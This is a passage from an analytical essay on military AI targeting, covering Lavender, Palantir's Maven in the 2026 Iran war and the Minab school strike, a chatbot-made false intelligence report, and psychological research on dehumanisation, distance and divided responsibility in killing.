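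Kahn and colleagues call the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They discuss this only in a footnote and rely on a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, so it is a second journalistic account rather than a separate finding. Hehir still treats the claim as established.

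Both accounts could be partly true, because a commander who accepts a high error rate has little reason to allow time for long reviews. But they imply different faults. A reviewer who had an hour for each target and chose to spend 20 seconds probably showed automation bias, whereas if her commander allowed her only 20 seconds, the fault was in command policy rather than her judgement. The 10 per cent error rate is a separate matter, because it describes the system and its data.

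A commander who accepts a known error rate is making a value judgement. By the rule used for the missile battery's threshold, a commander who strikes anyone the system marks with at least 90 per cent confidence treats killing a wrongly marked person as nine times as bad as sparing a real fighter. Many people would think that ratio far too low, especially since it leaves out the neighbours and relatives whom the same bomb may kill. The commander would be showing a cognitive bias if they habitually overrated the system, for instance by treating targets as 90 per cent certain when only 70 per cent were real fighters.

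In a fully autonomous weapon, the accepted confidence level would become a software setting. Without human review of each target, hasty approval would no longer be a factor, and the commander's choice of confidence level would matter more.

### Maven and the tempo of the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies and ranks targets, and recommends weapons. American forces relied on it heavily in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all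 of them.

In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), a Central Command spokesman said that AI screened incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on verification and higher-level analysis. This would be a benefit if analysts could use the time saved for that work, but not if commanders used it to strike more targets.

It is hard to tell how much of the tempo was due to Maven. The head of Central Command said the opening assault was nearly twice the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which implies that planners in 2003 managed about half as much without Maven. The difference in staff and speed is clearer. Kahn and colleagues write that information reached senior commanders for decision in minutes, rather than the hours or days it used to take.

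Faster targeting does not necessarily kill more civilians, but there is little sign that it has protected them. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the American military's early use of AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, but this alone does not show that AI caused the increase, since the number and kind of strikes may have changed over the same period.

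### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. By June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm there, although American officials have confirmed to reporters that their forces were involved.

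#### An old record and a short deadline

The school building was once inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall went up to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, a preliminary inquiry found that Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

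An intelligence analyst identified some of the alterations as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times, also describes a missed note and unconnected systems. Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times were reporting on the same unpublished Pentagon inquiry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be.

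Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target. Confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout, and no reviewer seems to have corrected the mistaken classification.

Decisions by their superiors made it harder for the reviewers to find the error. Talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, so staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the software for developing targets contained such alerts.

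#### Whether reviewers trusted the software too much

If officials ignored the software's alerts, they almost certainly did not trust it too much at that point. CNN's account suggests that commanders knew some of the intelligence was old and accepted the risk of using it, which would be a failure of command policy.

Bloomberg reported that some personnel expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which is closer to automation bias. Someone with that expectation may make an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the file is sound. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. If Palantir is right about Maven's role, these personnel were relying on a check that Maven did not perform.

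Individual bias therefore has the weakest evidence of the three explanations. There is broad agreement that the data were out of date. Several accounts that draw on officials describe a rushed process with fewer safeguards, and the claims of staffing cuts and ignored alerts are specific enough for a published inquiry to confirm or refute. But to show that a particular reviewer was biased, investigators would need to know what she saw and how long she had to review the target. An internet search might have led her to the school's website, though she would have needed a reason to search.

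#### What remains unknown about AI's role

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has not publicly answered. Former military officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people, pointing to stale data that people had compiled for Maven. Pentagon investigators reportedly listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times).

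These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People can create an error that software then passes on quickly, and other people can miss it because they assume the software has already caught any errors. Nobody has publicly established whether any AI component proposed the school as a target, raised its priority or only passed along its coordinates.

The full report might settle this, but the Pentagon had not released it by late November 2026, although officials had described it as nearly complete for months. Even the full report may not settle the question. Hehir notes that when journalists and others pressed for answers about strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether it had used AI.

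#### Changes since the strike

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and look for information that could disqualify a target. Central Command has also added open-source data on where civilians are, made dozens of adjustments to Maven and begun using AI to check what a building is for. These details come from *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a second-hand account of a Bloomberg report on the Russian site 72news.ru, so they need some caution. According to the same article, some defence officials privately think another strike like the one in Minab is still likely.

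A second check is useful if it draws on evidence that the first one lacked, such as the analyst's note from 2019. If it only consults the same database, it will find the same military compound. The new functions may also lead reviewers to assume that Maven catches old intelligence. Because this would now be partly true, reviewers could find it even harder to know when to doubt the system.

Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is failing to check results after a strike, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same mistakes faster. He also says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

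The missiles in the Minab attack appear to have gone where people sent them, and the attack was not carried out by a fully autonomous weapon. But an autonomous weapon that took its list of military sites from the same database would have made the same mistake, with fewer people able to notice it.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN in September, relying on unnamed sources. No weapon selected a target here, and the AI was an ordinary chatbot. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* sets out what happened:

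1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. Officers treated it as a normal report and began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
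5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that an analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unclear what made officials look again. A second look would be reassuring only if it came from a routine check that worked as planned, rather than from one suspicious officer who happened to ask a question.

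Keating calls the analyst's mistake a textbook example of automation bias. The analyst apparently accepted a conclusion that one source called "entirely false". Keating may be right, but nobody has said whether the manifest plainly contradicted that conclusion or was too obscure for the analyst to judge.

The officers who read the report made a different error. They trusted its format, which normally meant that a trained person had weighed the sources. If they did not know that a chatbot had written the report, they cannot have been deferring to a machine. Trusting the format had been reasonable for years, until anyone with a chatbot could produce it in minutes.

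Bad data may have played a smaller part here than in Minab, since the known error arose when the chatbot interpreted the information. Policy clearly contributed. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that parts of the US government use different AI systems under different rules, with no single standard for checking their output. If every report had to disclose AI assistance, readers of this one would have had a reason to doubt it before the aircraft took off.

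The outcome also shows that human review can work. The officials who caught the error faced an obviously grave decision and had enough time to examine the source. A reviewer with 1,000 targets lacks that time for most of them, and most of the decisions are not so obviously grave. One caught error also does not show how many others went unnoticed. For autonomous weapons, the danger lies in the orders people give beforehand, since a commander who believed such a report could send a weapon to the intended ship for a mistaken reason.

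### What operators in Ukraine can review

Ukraine's Avengers decision-support system can identify up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to The Cipher Brief. That averages one every 50 seconds. People must validate the targets, and The Cipher Brief asks when this validation stops being real because exhausted analysts are approving proposals they cannot meaningfully reassess.

The volume of targets alone doesn't show that human approval in Ukraine has become nominal. If 100 people shared the work, each would have about 17 targets a day. Munitions are also scarce, which gives commanders a good reason to reject weak proposals. But front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the troops they should have, and some have 30 per cent, so they may lack people to check targets. Nominal approval is therefore a plausible worry, but The Cipher Brief gives no figures for how often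 Ukrainian reviewers approve wrong targets.

Reviewers who look only at the software's proposals will also miss any target it fails to detect, however carefully they work. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for the front, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Jamming also limits review. A pilot who controls a drone by radio can normally watch the target and call off the attack until the last moments. If the enemy jams the signal, she loses the video feed and control of the drone. Some drones therefore navigate through jamming or guide themselves over the final stretch, which makes them partly autonomous even though a person has chosen the target. The pilot has approved only what she saw before the link failed. If a civilian then walks up to the target, she will not know and could not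 stop the attack if she did.

The operator's judgement may have been excellent, so training her to resist automation bias would not help. The useful decisions come earlier, when commanders choose how long a drone may fly without contact and how close to civilians they will use it. A fully autonomous drone would be out of contact for its whole search for a target, and its operator would have approved a type of vehicle without ever seeing the one it hit.

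## Dehumanisation of the people who are targeted

An operator who approves a type of vehicle as a target never considers the particular people inside the vehicle her drone destroys. Critics of autonomous weapons call this dehumanisation, and they object most strongly to weapons built to attack people directly. But they use the word for three different things, and evidence that one of them happens does not show that the others do.

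Imagine a gun that guards a stretch of border and fires at anything with the heat, size and gait of an adult.

- The commander who installs it may think of the people across the border as vermin, which is a dehumanising attitude.
- The gun's software handles each person as a set of sensor readings, whatever the commander thinks of them. This is a procedure.
- Besides losing their lives, the people it kills may suffer a wrong to their dignity, because nobody regarded them as human beings before killing them.

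Reducing people to sensor data and despising them can each happen without the other. A commander who respects his enemies can install an autonomous gun, and a soldier with a knife can despise his victim. A hospital monitor also turns a patient into readings, and few people would say that this wrongs her.

Only the attitude can be a cognitive bias, because it involves a judgement that can be mistaken. If the commander believes that the people across the border feel less pain or grief than his own people, he is wrong about a fact, and the mistake can change his decisions. Under the threshold rule for the missile battery, someone who thinks a wrong shot is four times as bad as a miss should fire only when more than 80 per cent certain. If he gives the possible victims half as much weight, a wrong shot becomes only twice as bad as a miss, and his threshold falls to 67 per cent. A commander who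 knows that the people across the border suffer as much as anyone and doesn't care has bad values, but not necessarily a distorted belief.

A survey cannot settle whether the procedure wrongs anyone, because that is a moral question. But the procedure may also encourage the attitude, if people who handle others as sensor readings come to think less of them, and researchers could test whether they do.

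### How psychologists measure the attitude

The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two ways of dehumanising people. One is to liken them to animals, by denying them traits that supposedly separate humans from other species, such as civility, refinement and intelligence. The other is to liken them to machines or objects, by denying them warmth, emotion and other traits that seem basic to human nature. People can do one without the other. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which Anglo-Australians rated ethnic Chinese people below themselves on the warm, emotional traits but above themselves on the uniquely human ones.

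Questions about traits measure dehumanisation indirectly. Kteily and colleagues developed the Ascent scale to measure blatant dehumanisation, in which people openly deny that others are fully human. The scale uses the popular picture of human evolution, with five silhouettes ranging from a creature on all fours to an upright modern human. Participants move a slider between 0 and 100 to show how evolved they consider the average member of a group. The researchers subtract this rating from the participant's rating of their own group, so a score of 20 means the participant rated the other group 20 points lower.

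The scale is fairly reliable (scores correlated at 0.60 when the same people answered twice), but its instructions tell participants that some people "seem no different than lower animals", which may encourage them to agree (the instructions are reprinted in *Blatant Dehumanization of People with Obesity*). A group's rating can also depend on which other groups are on the list, according to *Salience Matters*.

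A larger gap between people's ratings of their own group and another can also reflect more pride in their own. Shortly after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, Americans rated Arabs 15.6 points below Americans on average, compared with 10.8 points in samples from two months earlier. Most of the increase came from higher ratings of Americans.

### Support for strikes and acceptance of civilian deaths

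In the survey of 345 people after the Boston bombing, participants who dehumanised Arabs more on the Ascent scale were more supportive of drone strikes. The link was no longer significant once Kteily and colleagues adjusted for how threatening participants thought Arabs were, so fear may explain much of it. They also surveyed 128 non-Muslim Britons a few days after two men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in London. In that survey, the link between dehumanisation and support for drone strikes remained after they adjusted for anti-Muslim prejudice, but they did not separately adjust for perceived threat.

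A weapon that turns people into data seems closer to treating them as objects than as animals, and the evidence on that form of dehumanisation is mixed. Americans who denied Arabs warm, emotional traits were more supportive of drone strikes, even after the researchers adjusted for threat. In the British survey, denying Muslims those traits did not predict any of the outcomes once the researchers adjusted for the Ascent scale.

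Most of this research records opinions, but in one study Kteily and colleagues gave 160 Americans a dollar each to keep or donate to civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. Participants who dehumanised Arabs more tended to give less.

*The enemy as animal* (Bruneau and Kteily, 2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war. Israelis placed Palestinians 40 points below themselves on the Ascent scale, and Palestinians placed Israelis 37 points below themselves. The Israelis then imagined that their army could save a wounded soldier by firing a mortar shell into a crowded neighbourhood in Gaza. On average, they said 575 Palestinian civilian deaths would be acceptable, and half of them chose 1,000, the highest answer the survey allowed.

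Israelis who dehumanised Palestinians to a greater degree accepted more deaths, but the link was weak after adjustment for political views, perceived power, age, gender and education. An increase of one standard deviation in dehumanisation went with an increase of 0.12 standard deviations in the number of deaths accepted (β = 0.12). Scoring 35 points higher on dehumanisation went with accepting about 55 more deaths. The link may be stronger than this, because many people chose the maximum and the question could not distinguish among them. Palestinians answered a different question, about saving one Palestinian man if four Israeli children would die as a result, and their answers had no significant link with dehumanisation after similar adjustments.

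*The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence, combining 120 studies with a total of 128,022 participants. It found a correlation of 0.35 between dehumanisation and support for violence. Differences in dehumanisation therefore account statistically for about 12 per cent (0.35 squared) of the differences in that support, which is substantial for an attitude but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Nearly all the results came from the United States, Britain and Germany.

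Landry and colleagues collected seven new samples from the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India, Israel and the Palestinian diaspora. Dehumanisation predicted support for extreme violence in all seven, even when the researchers adjusted for several kinds of dislike. The link was weakest among Indian Hindus (β = 0.14) and strongest among Ukrainians (β = 0.40).

Correlations cannot show whether dehumanisation causes support for violence, so Landry and colleagues also ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Some of them read an article and watched a video in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse about invading Ukraine. Afterwards, they dehumanised Russian soldiers 0.48 standard deviations less than the control group did, and their support for war crimes against those soldiers was 0.40 standard deviations lower. Lower dehumanisation statistically explained more of the difference in support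 for war crimes than any measure of dislike did. But the material also reduced dislike, and the control group saw nothing, so the experiment did not isolate dehumanisation as the cause. It also measured what people would support, which can differ from what they would do.

### Killing as a means and killing as punishment

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) argue that dehumanisation mainly makes instrumental violence easier, meaning harm done as a means to another end. They define dehumanisation as denying that people have mental capacities such as planning, feeling pain, and love. People who kill in anger, by contrast, often think their victims deserve it. To deserve punishment, a victim has to be able to plan a wrong and understand the suffering that follows, so an angry killer may need to see the victim as human.

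One study asked 101 people about drone strikes. Among participants whose questions focused on the deaths of Iraqi civilians, those who attributed less humanity to the civilians supported the strikes more (*r* = −0.34). Among those whose questions focused on the deaths of Islamic State terrorists, support was not significantly correlated with the humanity they attributed to the terrorists (*r* = 0.11). The civilian group had only about 50 people, so the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.07 to −0.56.

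Another experiment, with 363 participants, varied how human a victim seemed. Participants imagined being able to break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. When the motive was money, their average willingness was 3.90 if the description gave him a name and a personality, and 4.64 if it called him just a man. When the motive was his recruiting, the description made almost no difference (4.13 and 4.04). Rai and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two effects was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.086).

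Dehumanisation may distort judgements about bystanders more than judgements about the enemy. A commander who sends a weapon after militants usually wants them dead, whereas the deaths of families nearby are a side effect. He could see the militants as fully human and still set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high because he sees the civilians as less human.

Landry and colleagues did find links between dehumanisation and support for war crimes and genocide, violence that people often see as deserved. They attribute much of their disagreement with Rai and colleagues to definitions. Rai and colleagues measured whether people think an enemy can plan and suffer, but someone can believe that and still consider the enemy a lower form of life.

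### Whether "vermin" is only an insult

Over (2021), in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*, doubts that dehumanisation explains much. She argues that even in the supposedly classic cases, persecutors do not treat their victims like nonhuman things, but deny them some human qualities while attributing others to them. Killers who call people rats may also call them traitors and criminals, accusations that make sense only against humans. The philosopher Kate Manne makes the related objection that recognising people as human does less to make us treat them decently than the theory assumes (summarised in The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?*, 2021). On this view, calling people "vermin" expresses hatred, and someone who places the enemy near the ape on the Ascent scale may only be expressing how much she dislikes them.

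Psychologists who study dehumanisation disagree about how damaging Over's objections are. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accuse her of attacking a straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, think her objections mostly apply to an exaggerated version of the theory but raise questions the field needed.

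The figures from Landry and colleagues are evidence that dehumanisation is more than dislike. In their combined analysis, dehumanisation predicted support for violence after adjustment for dislike (β = 0.30), while dislike barely predicted it after adjustment for dehumanisation (β = 0.04). However, most of the older studies measured dislike only as general coldness, which is a poor proxy for hatred. The seven newer samples are more convincing because they also included measures of anger, disgust, contempt and hatred.

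Landry and colleagues also asked 1,180 people who had rated a group at 70 or below whether they meant it. Of these, 59 per cent said they believed the group was in some sense less than human, and 41 per cent said they were expressing something else. People may defend an answer they have just given, so the 59 per cent figure could be too high. Over's objection would still apply to about two in five of the ratings, but it does not seem to account for all of them.

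### The argument that autonomous weapons dehumanise

Hehir writes that autonomous weapons cannot tell a combatant from a child or recognise surrender, because algorithms perceive patterns without context. She gives this as the reason why the ICRC and many campaign groups want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. As it stands, this is mostly an argument about mistakes, and better sensors could weaken it. The ICRC and groups such as Stop Killer Robots also argue from dignity, which would apply to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. Step by step, the argument is:

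1. An autonomous weapon that attacks people selects them by matching sensor readings to a target profile.
2. The readings record things such as heat, shape and movement. They do not record that this is someone with a life to lose.
3. Respect for a person's dignity, even in lawful killing, requires another person to consider them as a human being and to be able to spare them.
4. When the weapon selects a target, nobody does this for the individual it is about to kill.
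5. The weapon therefore wrongs the people it kills, even when they are legitimate targets.

The first two steps describe how the weapon works. Heller would dispute the fourth step because he holds that the people who wrote the targeting rules have already decided to kill. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that deciding to kill a class of people is different from considering any one of them. The argument then depends mainly on the third step, which explains why that difference matters.

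#### Mines and artillery

A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and an artillery crew may shell a wood without seeing anyone in it. In both cases, the victims do not receive the consideration that the third step of the argument requires. If autonomous weapons are wrong for that reason, much of modern warfare seems to be wrong too.

Campaigners can accept this about anti-personnel mines, which most states have agreed to ban by joining the 1997 treaty. The treaty only modestly supports the argument, though, because the case for banning mines rested mainly on the civilians they kill long after a war has ended.

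The comparison with artillery is harder to dismiss, because few people want to ban artillery. The best reply is that the officer who orders the shelling considers a particular attack, with information about who is in the wood now, and can cease fire if that information changes. But this reply weakens the third step, which no longer requires anyone to consider each victim. An autonomous weapon that searched the same wood for ten minutes, on the same information and with someone able to stop it, would then be as acceptable as the shells, though one that searched a province for a week would not. The argument now supports limits on where and how long these weapons may search, but no longer supports a complete ban on aiming them at people.

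Familiarity may also make artillery seem more respectful than it is. *The geopolitics of militarism and humanitarianism* describes how people come to accept drone strikes as legitimate while regarding death by machete as inhuman, and argues that these judgements depend on history and colonial power. A weapon's unfamiliarity is therefore poor evidence that it violates dignity, and people may have grown used to older weapons that do violate it.

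#### Human hatred

Human presence at a killing does not guarantee respect for the person killed. Soldiers have massacred people they could see and hear, and some knew exactly whom they were killing. Defenders of autonomous weapons add that machines do not hate anyone.

Campaigners can reply that a soldier who murders a prisoner also violates dignity, so his crime does not excuse another violation. A human making the decision can at least show mercy. Removing the soldier also does not remove all the hatred, because a commander who despises a population can write a target profile that counts every adult man in a district as an enemy.

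The argument from dignity leaves a hard choice if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer people than soldiers would. Suppose soldiers guarding a checkpoint would wrongly kill ten civilians in a year and an autonomous gun would kill five. Anyone who prefers the soldiers for the sake of dignity has to explain why dignity justifies five more deaths, and many of the people at risk would presumably choose the gun. Dignity is a reason to prefer human decisions, but the argument provides no way to weigh it against lives.

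Survivors may also feel the loss of dignity. *Political violence and mental health outcomes among Palestinians* describes dehumanisation as including an erosion of dignity that can change how people see themselves when others treat their whole community as less than human. The paper is about political violence in general, so it cannot show that people find attack by a sensor more degrading than attack by a soldier.

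### A missile, a tank and a person

How far the charge of dehumanisation succeeds depends on what the weapon attacks.

| What the weapon attacks | What its profile describes | How someone can stop matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missiles | Speed, course and radar echo | Nobody is normally inside |
| Tanks | The heat, shape and sound of a vehicle | The crew can climb out |
| People | Body heat, outline and gait | They cannot leave their own bodies |

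The argument from dignity has almost no force against an anti-missile gun, because the gun's target profile describes an object with nobody in it. If the gun shoots down an airliner, the people responsible may have been reckless about the passengers' lives, but the fault is a mistaken identification, which would be just as bad if a person had made it.

An autonomous weapon that targets tanks is a difficult case for campaigners. It kills the crew because sensor readings match a profile, and nobody considers them as individuals. They may not appear in the data as people. The prohibition Hehir describes would not cover this weapon, because it applies only to weapons that target humans. One defence of this distinction is that the crew are no longer targeted if they abandon the tank, though they can do so only if they know they are under attack and have time. Anti-tank mines and artillery treat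 the crew in much the same way, so if this weapon is wrong because it dehumanises the crew, those weapons are wrong too.

The dehumanisation argument is strongest against a weapon that attacks people who match a sensor profile. A wounded soldier still gives off heat, and one who wants to surrender still has a human outline. Unless the weapon can recognise surrender and injury, a person who matches its profile can do little to make it stop. Such a weapon also gives a biased commander the most room to act on his bias, since the profile reflects his judgement about which people count as enemies. A commander who orders it to attack only people firing from a trench uses the same procedure as one who targets every adult in a village, but the second is far more likely to have a dehumanising attitude.

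### Whether using such weapons changes what people think of their targets

*Toward a humanized technology* argues that autonomous weapons remove emotion and moral judgement from violence, so that individuals and societies grow numb to it and come to see it as normal. The argument is theoretical, not experimental, and draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm.

None of the experiments described here shows that using autonomous or AI-assisted weapons increases dehumanisation. Kteily and colleagues asked people whether they supported drone strikes, but no participant operated a drone. The main results of Holbrook's simulated strikes and of *Black Box Warfare* concerned decisions about a machine's advice, not how human the targets seemed.

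A direct test would give officers the same evidence about the same people, then randomly assign half to choose each target themselves and half to write a target profile for an autonomous weapon. Both groups would then rate the people on measures of animal-like and object-like dehumanisation. Random assignment is essential because officers who already think little of the enemy may be keener to use such weapons.

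The result is hard to predict, partly because dehumanisation can follow a decision to harm as well as precede it. In a further experiment by Rai and colleagues, with 352 participants, those who imagined harming a stranger for money rated him as less human than did those who read a similar story without imagining any harm (3.91 against 4.46). They may have been making the act easier to justify to themselves. An officer who writes a profile might likewise dehumanise the many people it could kill. But if the machine makes her feel less responsible for the deaths, she may have less to justify, and so less reason to dehumanise the dead.

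## Distance from the killing and divided responsibility

An officer who writes a target profile for an autonomous weapon never sees the people the weapon kills, and she does not carry out the attack herself. Both facts could make the deaths easier for her to accept. Distance can make harm less vivid because a person far away sees and hears less of it. Acting through an intermediary, whether a machine or a chain of people, can weaken a person's sense of having caused the harm. Either condition can occur without the other. A sniper is far from his victim but knows that he fired the shot. An officer who watches from a few metres away as someone else carries out an execution he ordered is close to the victim but acts through an intermediary.

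Either effect can occur without causing a bias. A commander who feels little about a death may still estimate correctly how many people an attack will kill. She shows a bias if the lack of feeling leads her to underestimate the harm or her own part in it.

### Moral disengagement and the moral buffer

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off their own moral standards to do something those standards forbid. The review *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* describes his eight mechanisms, which include dehumanising victims and portraying harm as serving a worthy purpose. People can also shift responsibility to whoever gave the order, spread it across a group, or ignore the consequences of what they do.

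Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a related idea, the "moral buffer", an object or procedure that stands between people and the harm and lets them feel less responsible for it. Screens and automated recommendations can both be buffers. A buffer is part of a person's equipment or working routine, and it can make moral disengagement, which happens in the mind, easier. Cummings gives the example of hospital software that predicts when further treatment is futile. Doctors who follow it can tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off the life support. She also criticises a military planning tool that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature.

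Several steps of an autonomous attack could encourage disengagement or supply a buffer:

| Step | How a person could disengage | What could act as a buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and commanders write the target profile | Each thinks of the deaths as mostly the others' doing | The software that will apply the profile |
| A commander activates the weapon | She thinks that whoever approved the weapon is responsible | A confidence score or a completed checklist |
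| A supervisor watches and may veto | She thinks of an attack she allows as the machine's act | A display that shows symbols instead of people |
| Staff assess the results | They ignore deaths that nobody has counted | A report that lists only the targets destroyed |

These are possibilities, and it takes experiments to show whether people really behave this way.

### Killing from another room

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Cummings reports that 35 per cent refused when the victim was out of sight and contact, and 70 per cent refused when he was close by. She also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who found many refusals to kill in hand-to-hand fighting but virtually none at long range. Grossman's comparison is harder to interpret because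 soldiers at close range differ from bomber crews in their training, their fear and the danger they face.

Researchers cannot ethically test whether people kill other people more readily from a distance, so Abraham Rutchick and colleagues used ladybirds. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the experiment, in which 317 students operated a machine that appeared to grind up the insects but actually killed none. Each student had to kill at least two and could kill up to ten. Students beside the machine killed fewer than those who operated it from another room over a video link. Telling the remote students that the machine was on the other side of the country, instead of in the same building, made no significant difference.

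A replication with 205 students gave a weaker result. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, report that remote students killed an average of 4.96 insects beyond the minimum, and those in the same room killed 4.37. Chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.19). The remote students felt significantly less bad about the killing, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative emotion, against 5.91 for the others. In the first experiment, the difference in killing was significant but the difference in emotion was not. Remote participants killed more and felt less bad in both experiments, so distance probably has some effect, but its effect on killing may be very small.

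It is also unclear whether distance works by making harm less vivid. The remote students in the replication felt farther from the insects, but they did not rate the experience as significantly less vivid or real. Katz and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which distance reduces bad feelings and so leads to more killing. But students reported their feelings only afterwards, and by then those who had killed many insects may have persuaded themselves that it was not so bad.

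Both groups killed with the same machine, so these experiments separate the effect of distance from that of an intermediary fairly well. But the students' task was very unlike a military decision, since they were crushing insects in what they thought was a product test, with no enemy, orders or danger.

In *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016) had 15 people shoot soldiers and spare civilians in a virtual desert, seen either from about two metres away or from above. Another 15 only had to spot the soldiers. Distance did not significantly change how fast people responded or how many mistakes they made. Brain recordings suggested that the shooters were less aroused when they saw the scene from above, which Petras and colleagues interpret as weaker moral engagement. But the shooting task also had gunshots and falling bodies, so it may simply have been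 more exciting at close range. The brain signal they had originally chosen to measure moral conflict did not support their interpretation either, because distance affected it similarly in both tasks.

### Causing harm through someone else

The "sense of agency" is the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. Asking people about it directly is unreliable, because those who have caused harm may play down their part to avoid blame, as *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* points out. Researchers therefore often ask people to estimate the time between an action, such as pressing a key, and its result. People tend to judge the interval shorter when they acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

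In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) used this method with groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a real, painful shock and earned the agent five cents. In one condition she chose freely, and in the other the commander told her what to do. Participants rated their responsibility as agents at 89 per cent when they chose freely and 41 per cent when they obeyed orders. Their average time estimates rose from 437 milliseconds when they chose freely to 487 under orders, which also suggests a weaker sense of agency.

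It is unclear whether the commanders felt the responsibility that the agents no longer felt. Participants rated their responsibility at 81.5 per cent when they gave the orders, but their time estimates were almost the same as when they only watched (477 and 475 milliseconds). They may have known that they ought to feel responsible without fully feeling it. Commanders also spoke while agents pressed a key, which may have affected the commanders' estimates because the sense of agency depends partly on bodily movement.

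A weaker sense of agency did not reliably lead to more harm. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than as free agents (29.2). In a second experiment, where commanders gave orders by pressing a key, participants chose fewer shocks as commanders (31.3) than as free agents (36.3).

#### When a machine carries out the order

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants could order an agent to shock a victim. The agent was a human in some trials and a simple robot in others. Brain regions linked to empathy responded less to the victim's pain when participants sent an order than in an earlier study where participants gave the shocks themselves. This is consistent with an intermediary acting as a moral buffer, but the brain results exclude 12 of the 40 participants because they ordered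 too few shocks. These may have been the people who cared most about the victim.

There was little sign that the robot was a stronger buffer than a person. In a separate part of the study, time estimates did not differ between participants who decided for themselves and those who passed on the experimenter's order, whether a human or a robot carried it out. One brain response was larger with the robot, a possible sign that people find it harder to share responsibility with a machine than with another person.

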